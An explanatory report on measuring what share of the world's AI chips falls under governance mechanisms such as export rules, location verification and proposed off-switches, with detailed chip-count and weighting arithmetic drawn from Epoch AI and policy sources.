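# Measuring the share of global AI compute covered by governance mechanisms

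## What a coverage share measures

A coverage share is the fraction of the world's AI computing capacity, or compute, that falls under some governance mechanism. A governance mechanism is any legal, institutional or technical arrangement that lets an authority know of, verify or limit the use of AI chips. Examples include a rule that cloud companies must report their largest customers, a check on a chip's physical location, and a circuit that keeps a chip from running without a license. AI chips, also called accelerators, are data-center processors specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research organization Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025.

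The share is a ratio of two totals in the same unit. The numerator is the compute that the mechanism covers, and the denominator is all the compute counted. The world's stock consists of many types of chip, so both totals are sums over types:

coverage share = Σ (n × w × f) ÷ Σ (n × w)

For each type of chip, n is the number of units, w is the weight of one unit, and f is the fraction of units that the mechanism covers. If every chip has a weight of 1, the result is a share of chips. If the weight is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, the result is a share of computing performance, and if the weight is its memory in gigabytes, the result is a share of memory. A weight of zero excludes a type from the calculation.

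The fraction f can be between 0 and 1 for a given type. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. The most readily available is the use of cloud providers' billing records, which already show chip types and chip-hours. Those records cover an H100 that a customer rents from a provider but not an identical H100 in a company's own server room. How much control the authority needs over a chip before counting it toward f is a separate question with several defensible answers.

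The choice of weight can affect a coverage share more than anything the mechanism does. In a hypothetical example, a mechanism covers none of the 900,000 units of an old chip and all 100,000 units of a new one. The new chip is ten times as fast, has two and a half times the memory, and is the only one of the two that can join a large cluster.

| What a unit counts for | Weight of old chip | Weight of new chip | Coverage share |
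|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Memory | 1 | 2.5 | 22% |
| Operations per second | 1 | 10 | 53% |
| Ability to join a large cluster | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Nobody has moved, sold or altered a chip between the first row and the last. A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. With averages taken over individual chips, the formula becomes

weighted share = share of chips + Cov(w, f) ÷ mean(w)

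where Cov(w, f) is the covariance of weight and coverage, a measure of how far the two rise together. For operations per second in the example, that gives 0.10 + 0.81 ÷ 1.9, or 0.53. The covariance is zero if the mechanism reaches heavy and light chips in equal proportion, and then every weight yields the same answer. A mechanism that arrives with new chips will almost always look better by performance than by count, since new chips are faster. A register that somebody compiled once and never updated will look worse.

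The effect is large in the real stock too. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units in Epoch AI's count but over 66% of the computing capacity, so its average chip was about twice as powerful as the average of the rest. A mechanism present in every Nvidia chip and in no other would cover about half of the chips but about two thirds of the performance. The gap widens when the other chips are weaker still. Epoch AI estimated that in 2026 Nvidia would produce 5.9 million AI chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei would produce 1.5 million, or 880,000 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is a chip's rated performance divided by that of one H100). If a mechanism covered all of Nvidia's output and none of Huawei's, its share of the two firms' production would be 80% by count and 96% by performance. These production figures are flows, the compute added in a year, rather than the stock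 installed at a date. The formula works for either, provided that the numerator and denominator are both flows or both stocks.

### Arithmetic, memory and links

The weights give different results because an AI chip supplies several things, in proportions that vary between chip models. Two accelerators can differ widely in memory, silicon area and packaging, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives as a reason not to rely on chip counts alone.

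The arithmetic happens on the logic die, a piece of silicon with a large number of small arithmetic units. Makers state the combined peak rate of these units in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. The rate means little without the number format. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits in each number doubles the throughput, and NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100, its flagship of 2020, shows exactly this: 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. (The A100's 8-bit figure is for integers, so strictly speaking it is not a FLOP/s figure at all.)

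Data sheets can also mislead because makers advertise a higher rate "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero if the zeros in the model follow a fixed pattern. The A100 sheet lists both rates, while the H100 sheet lists the sparse rates and says in a footnote that the rates without sparsity are half as high. Comparing the A100's 312 trillion operations per second without sparsity to the H100's 1,979 trillion with it makes an H100 seem equivalent to more than six A100s at 16 bits, when the ratio is a little over three if both rates are measured the same way.

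High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that sit next to the logic die and connect to it through thousands of very fine wires. Its capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes apiece could just hold it, with no room for the working data that training adds. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes in that time, so it has to do almost 300 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units fully used.

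Two kinds of links connect a chip to other chips. A scale-up interconnect, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins a small group of chips so tightly that they work almost as one. NVIDIA (2020) wrote that a whole A100 server node functions "as a single gigantic GPU". On the H100, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the server. A scale-out network, which is slower still, joins servers or scale-up groups into a cluster of thousands of chips. Chip counts generally exclude this equipment. Epoch AI, which derives Nvidia's chip numbers from its revenue, calls networking vitally important for building clusters but mostly ignores networking revenue because it aims to count chips.

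At least one government has used networking speed to define which clusters a rule covers. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, required reporting for clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking, as Ansari recounts. Whether a cluster meets the first condition again depends on the number format. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and half as many at 8 bits.

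A large training run uses arithmetic, memory and links together. Engineers split the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) across the chips of one or more scale-up groups, then run many copies of the model in parallel on different pieces of the training data. In each step, every chip fetches its part of the weights from HBM, multiplies them with the data and exchanges intermediate results with neighboring chips, one layer at a time. The copies then combine their corrections over the scale-out network and update their weights before the next step. As runs grow to tens of thousands of chips, communication takes a larger share of the time and arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data, so a run achieves only part of the FLOP/s on the data sheet.

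Training sets a model's weights, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can do both, though inference usually needs far fewer of them to work together.

The table gives ratings for five chips. The A100 and H100 ratings are the figures without sparsity from Nvidia's data sheets, and the others follow Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. A dash marks a missing figure.

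| Chip | Peak rate, trillions of operations per second | Memory and its bandwidth | Scale-up group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB, SXM) | 312 (16-bit); 624 (8-bit, integer) | 80 GB HBM2e; 2.04 TB/s | 4, 8 or 16 chips; 600 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | 990 (16-bit); 1,979 (8-bit) | 80 GB HBM; 3.35 TB/s | 4 or 8 chips; 900 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 8 stacks of HBM; 8 TB/s | 72 chips (NVL72 rack) |
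| Huawei Ascend 910C | – | 128 GB HBM; 3.2 TB/s | 384 chips (CloudMatrix 384) |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (8-bit); 2,000 (4-bit) | 144 GB HBM; 4 TB/s | – |

How much a 950DT counts for depends on the measure. It equals half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, about 1.2 H100s in memory bandwidth, and 1.8 in memory capacity. The B300 has nearly seven times its 4-bit arithmetic performance but only twice its bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 is a simpler case. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes it as essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100, so a denominator based on arithmetic counts the two chips nearly equally, while one based on memory gives the H200 more weight.

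### What the figure is for

People want a coverage share mainly to judge whether a mechanism could constrain frontier training, meaning the training of the most capable models of the time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that governance should target the handful of developers who typically train on more than 100,000 H100s or equivalent chips, and leave startups and academic researchers alone. On that view, a chip matters only as far as someone could use it in such a training run. Each denominator is meant to approximate that usability with something easier to count.

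The other use is to estimate how much compute an evader could still obtain, and for this the percentage can be badly misleading. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A mechanism that covered 90% of that would leave more than 1.5 million uncovered. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. If each chip counted as about one H100, the uncovered tenth would be enough for seven such machines.

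Even 99% coverage may not be enough. Executive Order 14110 also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. About 39,000 H100s can perform that many operations in 100 days, assuming they run at a plausible 30% of their rated 16-bit speed. One percent of the world's capacity is 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly four such runs at the same time.

That calculation assumes the evader can bring the uncovered chips together. If thousands of different owners hold eight chips each, no single party can train a frontier model on them, however many there are in total. One owner with all of them in a single cluster might be able to, yet the coverage share is the same in both cases. Judging this risk therefore also requires at least the absolute size of the uncovered remainder and some idea of how concentrated it is.

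### Published shares

*What Share of All Chips Are High-End Data Center AI Chips?* (Heim and Pilz, 2024) sets out a method for measuring a related quantity, AI chips' share of the semiconductor industry. It estimates that in 2022 they made up less than 1% of high-end chips (those from 7-nanometer processes or finer) and around 0.00026% of all chips, or roughly one in 400,000. O'Gara and colleagues cite the second figure as less than 0.00025% and give the year as 2023. They use it to argue that rules for AI chips need hardly affect other computing. Whether the denominator is high-end chips or all chips matters little for that argument, but it matters a great deal for working out what limits production. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging by value but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

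Neither result measures how many AI chips a mechanism reaches. The closest figure to a coverage share with a stated denominator comes from Pilz and colleagues, who report that their dataset of 500 AI supercomputers includes between 20% and 37% of the H100s Nvidia had produced by late 2024. But including an H100 in a research dataset does not give any authority power over it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports shares by owner, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% of the cumulative computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

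None of the works named here gives such a share for a governance mechanism. Ansari grades the 20 mechanisms by technical feasibility, from currently deployable to speculative, but a mechanism can be ready for use and still cover no compute. The speculative mechanisms need no estimate. For example, on-chip metering, in which the chip keeps a tamper-resistant count of its operations, still has no working prototype according to the assessment Ansari cites, so its coverage share is zero whichever denominator is used.

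## When a chip counts as covered

The fraction f in the coverage formula depends on what a mechanism must do to a chip before the chip counts as covered. A law can apply to a chip although no official knows where it is. An inspector can know exactly where it is and have no means of stopping it. Five levels keep these cases apart, in rising order of control:

1. Subject: a legal rule applies to the chip or its owner.
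2. Recorded: an authority has the chip in a register or knows its location.
3. Able: the chip could carry the mechanism without new hardware.
4. Reporting: the mechanism is on, and its reports reach someone other than the owner.
5. Restricted: the mechanism can limit the chip's use even if the owner resists.

Each level has its own f, and therefore its own coverage share. Suppose a country passes a registration law that applies to all 1,000 of its AI chips. Owners register 700 of them, 600 could run location software, 50 do run it, and nobody can disable any of them remotely. Coverage is 100%, 70%, 60%, 5% or 0%, depending on the level, and an official could truthfully announce any of these figures. Coverage need not fall from each level to the next, since many chips could report their location in places where no law requires it.

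### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is a US bill, introduced in May 2025, intended to stop exported AI chips from reaching countries such as China. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of it to the House's annual defense bill. That version covers chips and computers in certain export-control classes (3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, plus related and equivalent items) if their makers designed or marketed them for data centers. It does not cover ordinary central processors or network switch chips.

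Under the Act's main duty, the Secretary of Commerce must, within a year of enactment, require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An H100 that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stays with the same owner does not trigger the duty. It would be a legacy chip, one sold before a mechanism existed and not brought under one since. A separate clause lets the Secretary keep a record of exported products, with each one's location and current user, and its wording seems broad enough to include chips already abroad. The Act could therefore bring a legacy chip to the recorded level, but no further until someone resells or moves it.

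The Act exempts chips inside the United States. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States held about 75% of the computing performance in their supercomputer dataset in March 2025. If global AI compute is distributed similarly, the Act could apply to at most about a quarter of it.

The Huizenga text allows periodic on-site audits, periodic attestations by a company that keeps secure control of the chips, or electronic location checks, so a chip can be covered without reporting anything itself. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and parties. An exporter that relies on audits can comply fully while its chips remain at the recorded level. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents audits as a way to protect data centers that operate offline.

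The restricted level is outside the bill's aims. Under its rules of construction, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Two years after enactment, the Secretary must assess possible enhancements, and may require suitable ones within two years of completing the assessment. Those requirements would apply only when a product is exported or transferred abroad.

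The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the vote as 42 to 0. By November the Senate's version of the defense bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the latest account, reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final defense package in early December 2026. Both chambers still had to pass that package. They have passed one every year for half a century, so enactment is likely, but for now the Act covers no chips at any level.

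### Location by ping

Of the options in the bill, the electronic check, or ping, is the hardest to evade, according to MIT Technology Review's reporting as relayed by Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how it works. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

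distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,500 kilometers of the landmark server. The true distance will be shorter, because signals travel more slowly in optical fiber than light does in a vacuum, cables take detours and the chip needs time to compute its reply. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The check also relies on the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. If someone extracted that key, an ordinary computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place.

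The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, acknowledges that location checks running purely in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof circuits. But it argues that the circuits would probably need considerable research first, and that pings would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, found in September 2026 that pings were the cheapest option.

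Pings cannot locate a chip that is switched off, broken, still in its box, or running with its network connection cut. A missing reply doesn't show which of these applies, or whether the chip is in a warehouse in Johor or a data center in Shenzhen.

Defining the reporting level requires a time window and a rule for chips that don't respond. If an owner has 10,000 chips, of which 9,400 respond during a month, 500 are in storage and 100 are missing, the coverage share is 94% with all chips counted and almost 99% with the stored ones excluded. Excluding them makes sense for measuring compute in use that month, but not for judging what an evader could assemble, because the owner can switch on stored chips at any time. The Huizenga text would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs.

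Industry's public statements and its reported private ones differ on whether chips can do this. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. According to Transformer, developers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, which is better evidence than either statement.

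### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's product for this purpose is Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025. The owner installs an open-source program on each server, and it sends read-only data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists the supported generations as Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell (which includes the B300) and Vera Rubin. The A100's generation is older and is not on the list.

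The software also includes cryptographic attestation, a proof that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact, for Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not for Hopper. The demonstrations on H100s, which are Hopper chips, relied on the chip's ability to prove its identity, so the limitation is probably in the software rather than the chip.

Nvidia called the software "opt-in" in a December 2025 headline, and it became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. The announcement did not extend the requirement to US neoclouds or to companies that run chips for their own use. It also gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid,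 and Nvidia has disclosed no penalty for neoclouds that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Fleet Intelligence fits the reporting level, although its data go to Nvidia. Nvidia describes it as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, audits them. An analyst who requires continuous reporting to a government would put these chips one or two levels lower. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reported at launch that the software has no kill switch, so it does not reach the restricted level on any reading.

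A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent an H100 in Malaysia without moving any hardware. US rules on remote access, in force since November 19, 2026, address that case. Under these rules, a data center's chips are at the subject level because of who the customer is, and a ping showing that the chips are in the right country is no evidence that the data center complies.

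The table shows where six chips would stand on location verification if the Chip Security Act took effect as in the Huizenga text.

| Chip | Subject | Recorded | Able | Reporting | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New H100 export to Malaysia, answering pings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New H100 export to Malaysia, under yearly audits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| H100 in Malaysia since 2024, same owner | No | Only if Commerce uses its record power | Yes | No | No |
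| A100 resold within Malaysia, under yearly audits | Yes | Yes | Not with Nvidia's software | No | No |
| H100 in Texas | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| New H100 export, later smuggled into China and kept offline | Yes | At the wrong address | Yes | No | No |

The Act exists to catch smuggled chips, and a count at the subject level would include them as covered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025.

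### Retrofit or new silicon

Whether legacy chips can count as covered depends on how much an update can add to them. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's internal controllers, and a manufacturer can often replace it after the sale. New firmware or server software can report a chip's model, serial number and workload. It can also answer pings with a signed reply if the chip already contains a secret key that its owner cannot read. An update cannot add an equally trustworthy key, because anything delivered as software can be copied. For chips without such a key, the authority has to rely on paperwork and visits, which work regardless of a chip's age.

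Many legacy chips could reach the reporting level, but only if their owners cooperate. An owner who does not want to report can decline the firmware update or disconnect the server. A lock that exists only in firmware is also weak on chips already sold, because it restricts only the owners who agree to install it, and they are the least likely to need restricting.

Locating a chip and restricting it are separate functions. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes remote locking or throttling as something regulators might do once on-chip governance mechanisms exist.

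*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one possible mechanism, in which a manufacturer would build thousands of small security blocks into each chip, spread across its circuits. Each block would independently check for a valid, cryptographically signed license and disable the part of the chip it controls if it found none. To bypass the mechanism, an attacker would have to defeat many blocks rather than just one. The blocks use standard circuit components, so chip factories could make them with existing processes. But they have to be part of the chip's design before production, so an update can't add them to an H100.

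On-chip metering has the same limit if the counter needs its own protected circuits. So does any strong version of the bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027. According to Infobae, the bill would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. Firmware could perform that check on many existing chips, but preventing an owner from bypassing it by tampering with the hardware would probably require new chips.

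| Function | On chips already sold | Highest level for a legacy chip |
|---|---|---|
| Audit or inventory | Works on any chip | Recorded |
| Signed replies to pings | Needs a built-in key and a willing owner | Reporting |
| License check in firmware | Needs a willing owner | Reporting |
| Embedded off-switch | Not possible | None |

If a mechanism needs new silicon, f will always be zero for chip types that predate that silicon. The mechanism's coverage share can rise only as new chips enter the stock and old ones leave.

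### The 16-chip limit

One way to restrict an old chip without altering it is to put it in a building its owner does not control. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, drafted an international agreement that takes this approach. It would require monitoring at any facility with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors and guards would enforce the restrictions, so a chip's age would not matter. A monitored A100 could reach the restricted level if the monitors can cut its power.

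The drafters argue that states could consolidate most chips in this way, and the concentration of chips in large facilities supports their argument. Colossus alone had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and a facility of that size is hard to overlook, partly because analysts can track data centers from satellite images. Keeping compute outside monitoring without breaking the limit would also be laborious, since one percent of the world's capacity, about 150,000 H100-equivalents, would need more than 9,000 separate sites.

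Critics object that 16 is too low. The objection has some merit, at least for a site working alone. At 30% of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 4.8 × 10^15 operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, would take them about 670 years.

| H100s at one site | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.7 years | 670 years |
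| 100 | 13 months | 107 years |
| 1,000 | 39 days | 11 years |

A limit of 100, or even 1,000, would still keep a single site far from the largest training runs, so the case for a lower limit has to rest on other possibilities. Several sites might pool their chips over the internet, though slow links would greatly reduce their speed. Training methods also improve, and if a better method needed a tenth of the operations for the same result, the 6.7 years in the first row would fall to eight months. Deciding how much weight these possibilities deserve requires a judgment about future technology as well as arithmetic.

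The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is only about four new Nvidia chips, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies that the average new chip is worth about 3.9 H100s. A university laboratory with a single server of eight such chips would need monitoring. A rack of 72 chips would be over the limit even if each counted as only one H100.

The limit also caps the share of compute the agreement can cover. If facilities at or below the limit hold 5% of the world's compute, the agreement can cover no more than 95%, even if every party complies. A higher limit would remove more facilities from the numerator without changing the denominator.

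### Compute at each level in December 2026

US export controls and the new remote-access rules already place a large amount of compute at the subject level. None of the sources gives a total, which would depend on the rule chosen. The Chip Security Act and the MIRI draft add nothing to it because neither is in force.

No figure exists for the recorded level either. The register that the Huizenga text would permit does not exist, and the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 ended when the order was revoked. Nvidia says it checks customer sites after shipment to make sure its products have not moved, but it does not say how many chips those visits cover.

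A rough ceiling for the able level is Nvidia's share of computing capacity, which was over 60% in Epoch AI's count for late 2025. Somewhat less than Nvidia's whole share could run Fleet Intelligence, which supports only Hopper and later generations. Other designers' chips may be able to support similar software, which would raise the total.

Of the upper two levels, only reporting has a published count. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. Adding Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 production lowers the share to about 0.4%, and including other designers' 2026 output would lower it further.

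Measured by performance, the program's chips make up about 0.3% of the same enlarged stock if they are all H100s, and about 1% if they match the average new Nvidia chip. The vendor supplied the chip count, which, as TecnoAndroid points out, doesn't measure how well the software works against diversion.

Coverage at the restricted level is zero because no mechanism at that level is in force. The Chip Security Act would not require one, Fleet Intelligence does not contain one, and Petrie's off-switch is a proposal for future chips.

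## Counting chips

The coverage formula needs n, the number of chips of each type, and nobody publishes an exact figure for the whole world. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, comes closest. It estimates how many chips of each model the largest designers sold in each quarter, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. The method varies by designer because each discloses different information.

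### Nvidia's chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports what it earned from data-center computing products, with networking listed separately, but it does not report how many chips it sold. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the database gets from revenue to chips by division:

chips of one model = compute revenue × that model's share ÷ average price

Nvidia's compute revenue is the most reliable of the three inputs. It was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, of which software and cloud services made up a few percent at most. Each chip type's share of compute revenue comes largely from Nvidia's remarks to investors, such as its statement that Blackwell chips had reached nearly 70% of it in the quarter to April 2025. Prices are the least reliable input because they come from journalists and analysts who often disagree, so Epoch AI uses a price range for each chip model.

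In the three months to January 26, 2025, Blackwell's first large quarter, Nvidia's revenue from the chips was $11 billion, at an estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 each. Dividing that revenue by a price of $37,000 gives about 297,000 chips, and the ends of the price range give 333,000 and 262,000. About 71% of the fiscal quarter fell before New Year, so if sales were steady, about 212,000 of the chips were sold in the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for that quarter is 201,198. Epoch AI leaves its estimates unrounded so that they add up correctly, and for most chips the 90% interval extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

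Prices are an imperfect guide partly because some customers buy bare chips and others buy whole servers, whose price includes other parts. One estimate put the price of an eight-chip H100 server at 38% more than that of its chips alone. But Nvidia's own servers brought in only about a fifth of its data-center revenue in 2023, so the resulting error is probably under 10%. The database also merges similar models, such as the H200 with the H100, and assumes that Nvidia sold no L40s, a lesser data-center chip. The estimate therefore counts any spending on L40s as extra H100s.

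### The check against Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell GPUs the company had shipped through October, excluding China. These figures allow a direct test of the method.

| Generation | Nvidia's disclosure | Epoch AI's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell (B200 and B300) | 3 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
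| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | −2% |

The bottom row makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the two errors cancel in the chip count but not in computing performance, where a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. Nvidia's figures imply roughly 11.6 million H100-equivalents, while the estimate implies 10.7 million, about 8% less.

The Hopper result is also a weak test, since the disclosure influenced the estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a bug that had made Nvidia's prices too high in the model. Fixing it produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia said it had shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up with nearly the same total as before. Huang also gave Hopper revenue as $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, whereas the database's split of revenue yields about $126 billion. Revenue of $126 billion implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each,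 or 4.2 million at $30,000.

The Blackwell comparison is more informative, and the estimate for those chips fell short by almost half a million. The assumed prices may be too high, or some Blackwell revenue may have been counted as Hopper revenue. Epoch AI does not resolve the difference.

The disclosure can't be used to check the count of chips that Nvidia made for China. The largest group is the H20, a Hopper chip heavily downgraded to comply with US export rules. The database includes about 1.5 million of them. Reuters reported analysts' estimates of about 1 million H20s in 2024, close to the database's 963,000 for that year. This is somewhat reassuring, though the analysts' figures imply a price of about $12,000 per chip, nearly the same as the database assumes.

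### The other designers

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025, roughly 65% of it from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding up the cost of its parts and applying an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. This gives about $12,000 for a TPU v7 and about $4,100 for the older v6e, so a billion dollars buys 83,000 v7s or 244,000 v6es. Google does not disclose the mix. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions about mix and margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5% and its estimate of their combined performance rose by 36%.

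Amazon's count has changed the most. In January 2026 the database listed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, a figure inferred largely from satellite images of Amazon's biggest AI sites and from company statements. According to a note beside the entries, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total exceeded 2 million. Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted the company's number in March, so Trainium2 is now one of the better-documented chips. The main uncertainty is now Amazon's older chips, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to 1 million. That uncertainty amounts to about 4% of all the chips in the database but less than 1% of their combined performance.

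AMD reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from its server processors. It said the AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024, but for each quarter of 2025 the database relies on an estimated range for their share of data-center revenue. Across the quarters, these ranges go as low as 25% and as high as 53%.

The Huawei count is the weakest of the large counts. Epoch AI has no revenue figure to divide, so it chooses among outside estimates. For 2025 these ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail. It also suggests that the government may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

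Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, does publish its unit sales. The difficulty is that they include products other than data-center chips.

The table adds up the entries in the January 2026 edition of the database, with Amazon's later correction and Cambricon's chips included. The entries for Nvidia and Google stop around the end of October 2025 and AMD's stop at the end of September, while the others cover the whole year.

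| Designer | Chips, millions | H100-equivalents, millions | Weakest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.47 | 11.38 | Average prices |
| Google | 5.66 | 3.10 | Mix of TPU models |
| Amazon | 2.40 | 1.14 | Chips older than Trainium2 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.71 | Conflicting outside estimates |
| AMD | 0.79 | 1.02 | AI chips' share of revenue in 2025 |
| Cambricon | 0.14 | 0.04 | Performance of its main chip |
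| Total | 19.7 | 17.4 | |

### What counts as one chip

Huang's slide gave the number of Blackwell GPUs as 6 million, but according to a small note on the slide, Nvidia was counting two GPUs per chip. Each Blackwell package, the finished part that goes into a server, contains two logic dies, compared with one in a Hopper package. Nvidia counted each die as a GPU, so the 6 million GPUs make 3 million packages.

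This choice of unit can change a coverage share considerably. If a mechanism were in every Blackwell chip and no Hopper chip, Huang's figures imply that it would cover 43% of packages (3 million of 7 million) but 60% of dies (6 million of 10 million).

Other publications mix up the units. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes its method as counting "by GPU dies", yet gives 72 GPUs for a rack that holds 72 packages and 144 dies. "Chip" here means a package, which is the better unit for governance because it is the part that someone can ship, sell or steal.

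Small chips cause a different problem, because they increase the number of chips by a larger percentage than they increase total performance. In March 2026 Meta announced that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, which it designs for its own use. Most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's performance. If there were 300,000 of them, each a tenth as powerful as an H100, they would add 1.5% to the number of chips in the table and less than 0.2% to the performance.

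Cambricon's sales also include edge chips, which are cheap processors for use outside data centers. In 2024 it sold about 38,900 units. Epoch AI counts about 25,000 of them as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI accelerator, and the remaining 13,900 as edge chips. By that count, edge chips made up 36% of units but 0.5% of revenue, and sold for about 471 yuan ($65) each. Dividing 2025 edge revenue by the same price gives 7,200 edge chips, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s out of the 117,436 units sold that year.

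The 2024 split is less reliable than it looks because the 25,000 comes from Cambricon's total production that year, which also covers all product lines. The figure does agree with independent estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s, and an error of several thousand chips would barely change a world total of 20 million.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI estimates that the designers it doesn't track, including Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras, account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this partly on supply-chain data and partly on the judgment that analysts would have noticed another designer as large as AMD. These designers' share of the number of chips could exceed 10% if many of their chips are as small as Meta's.

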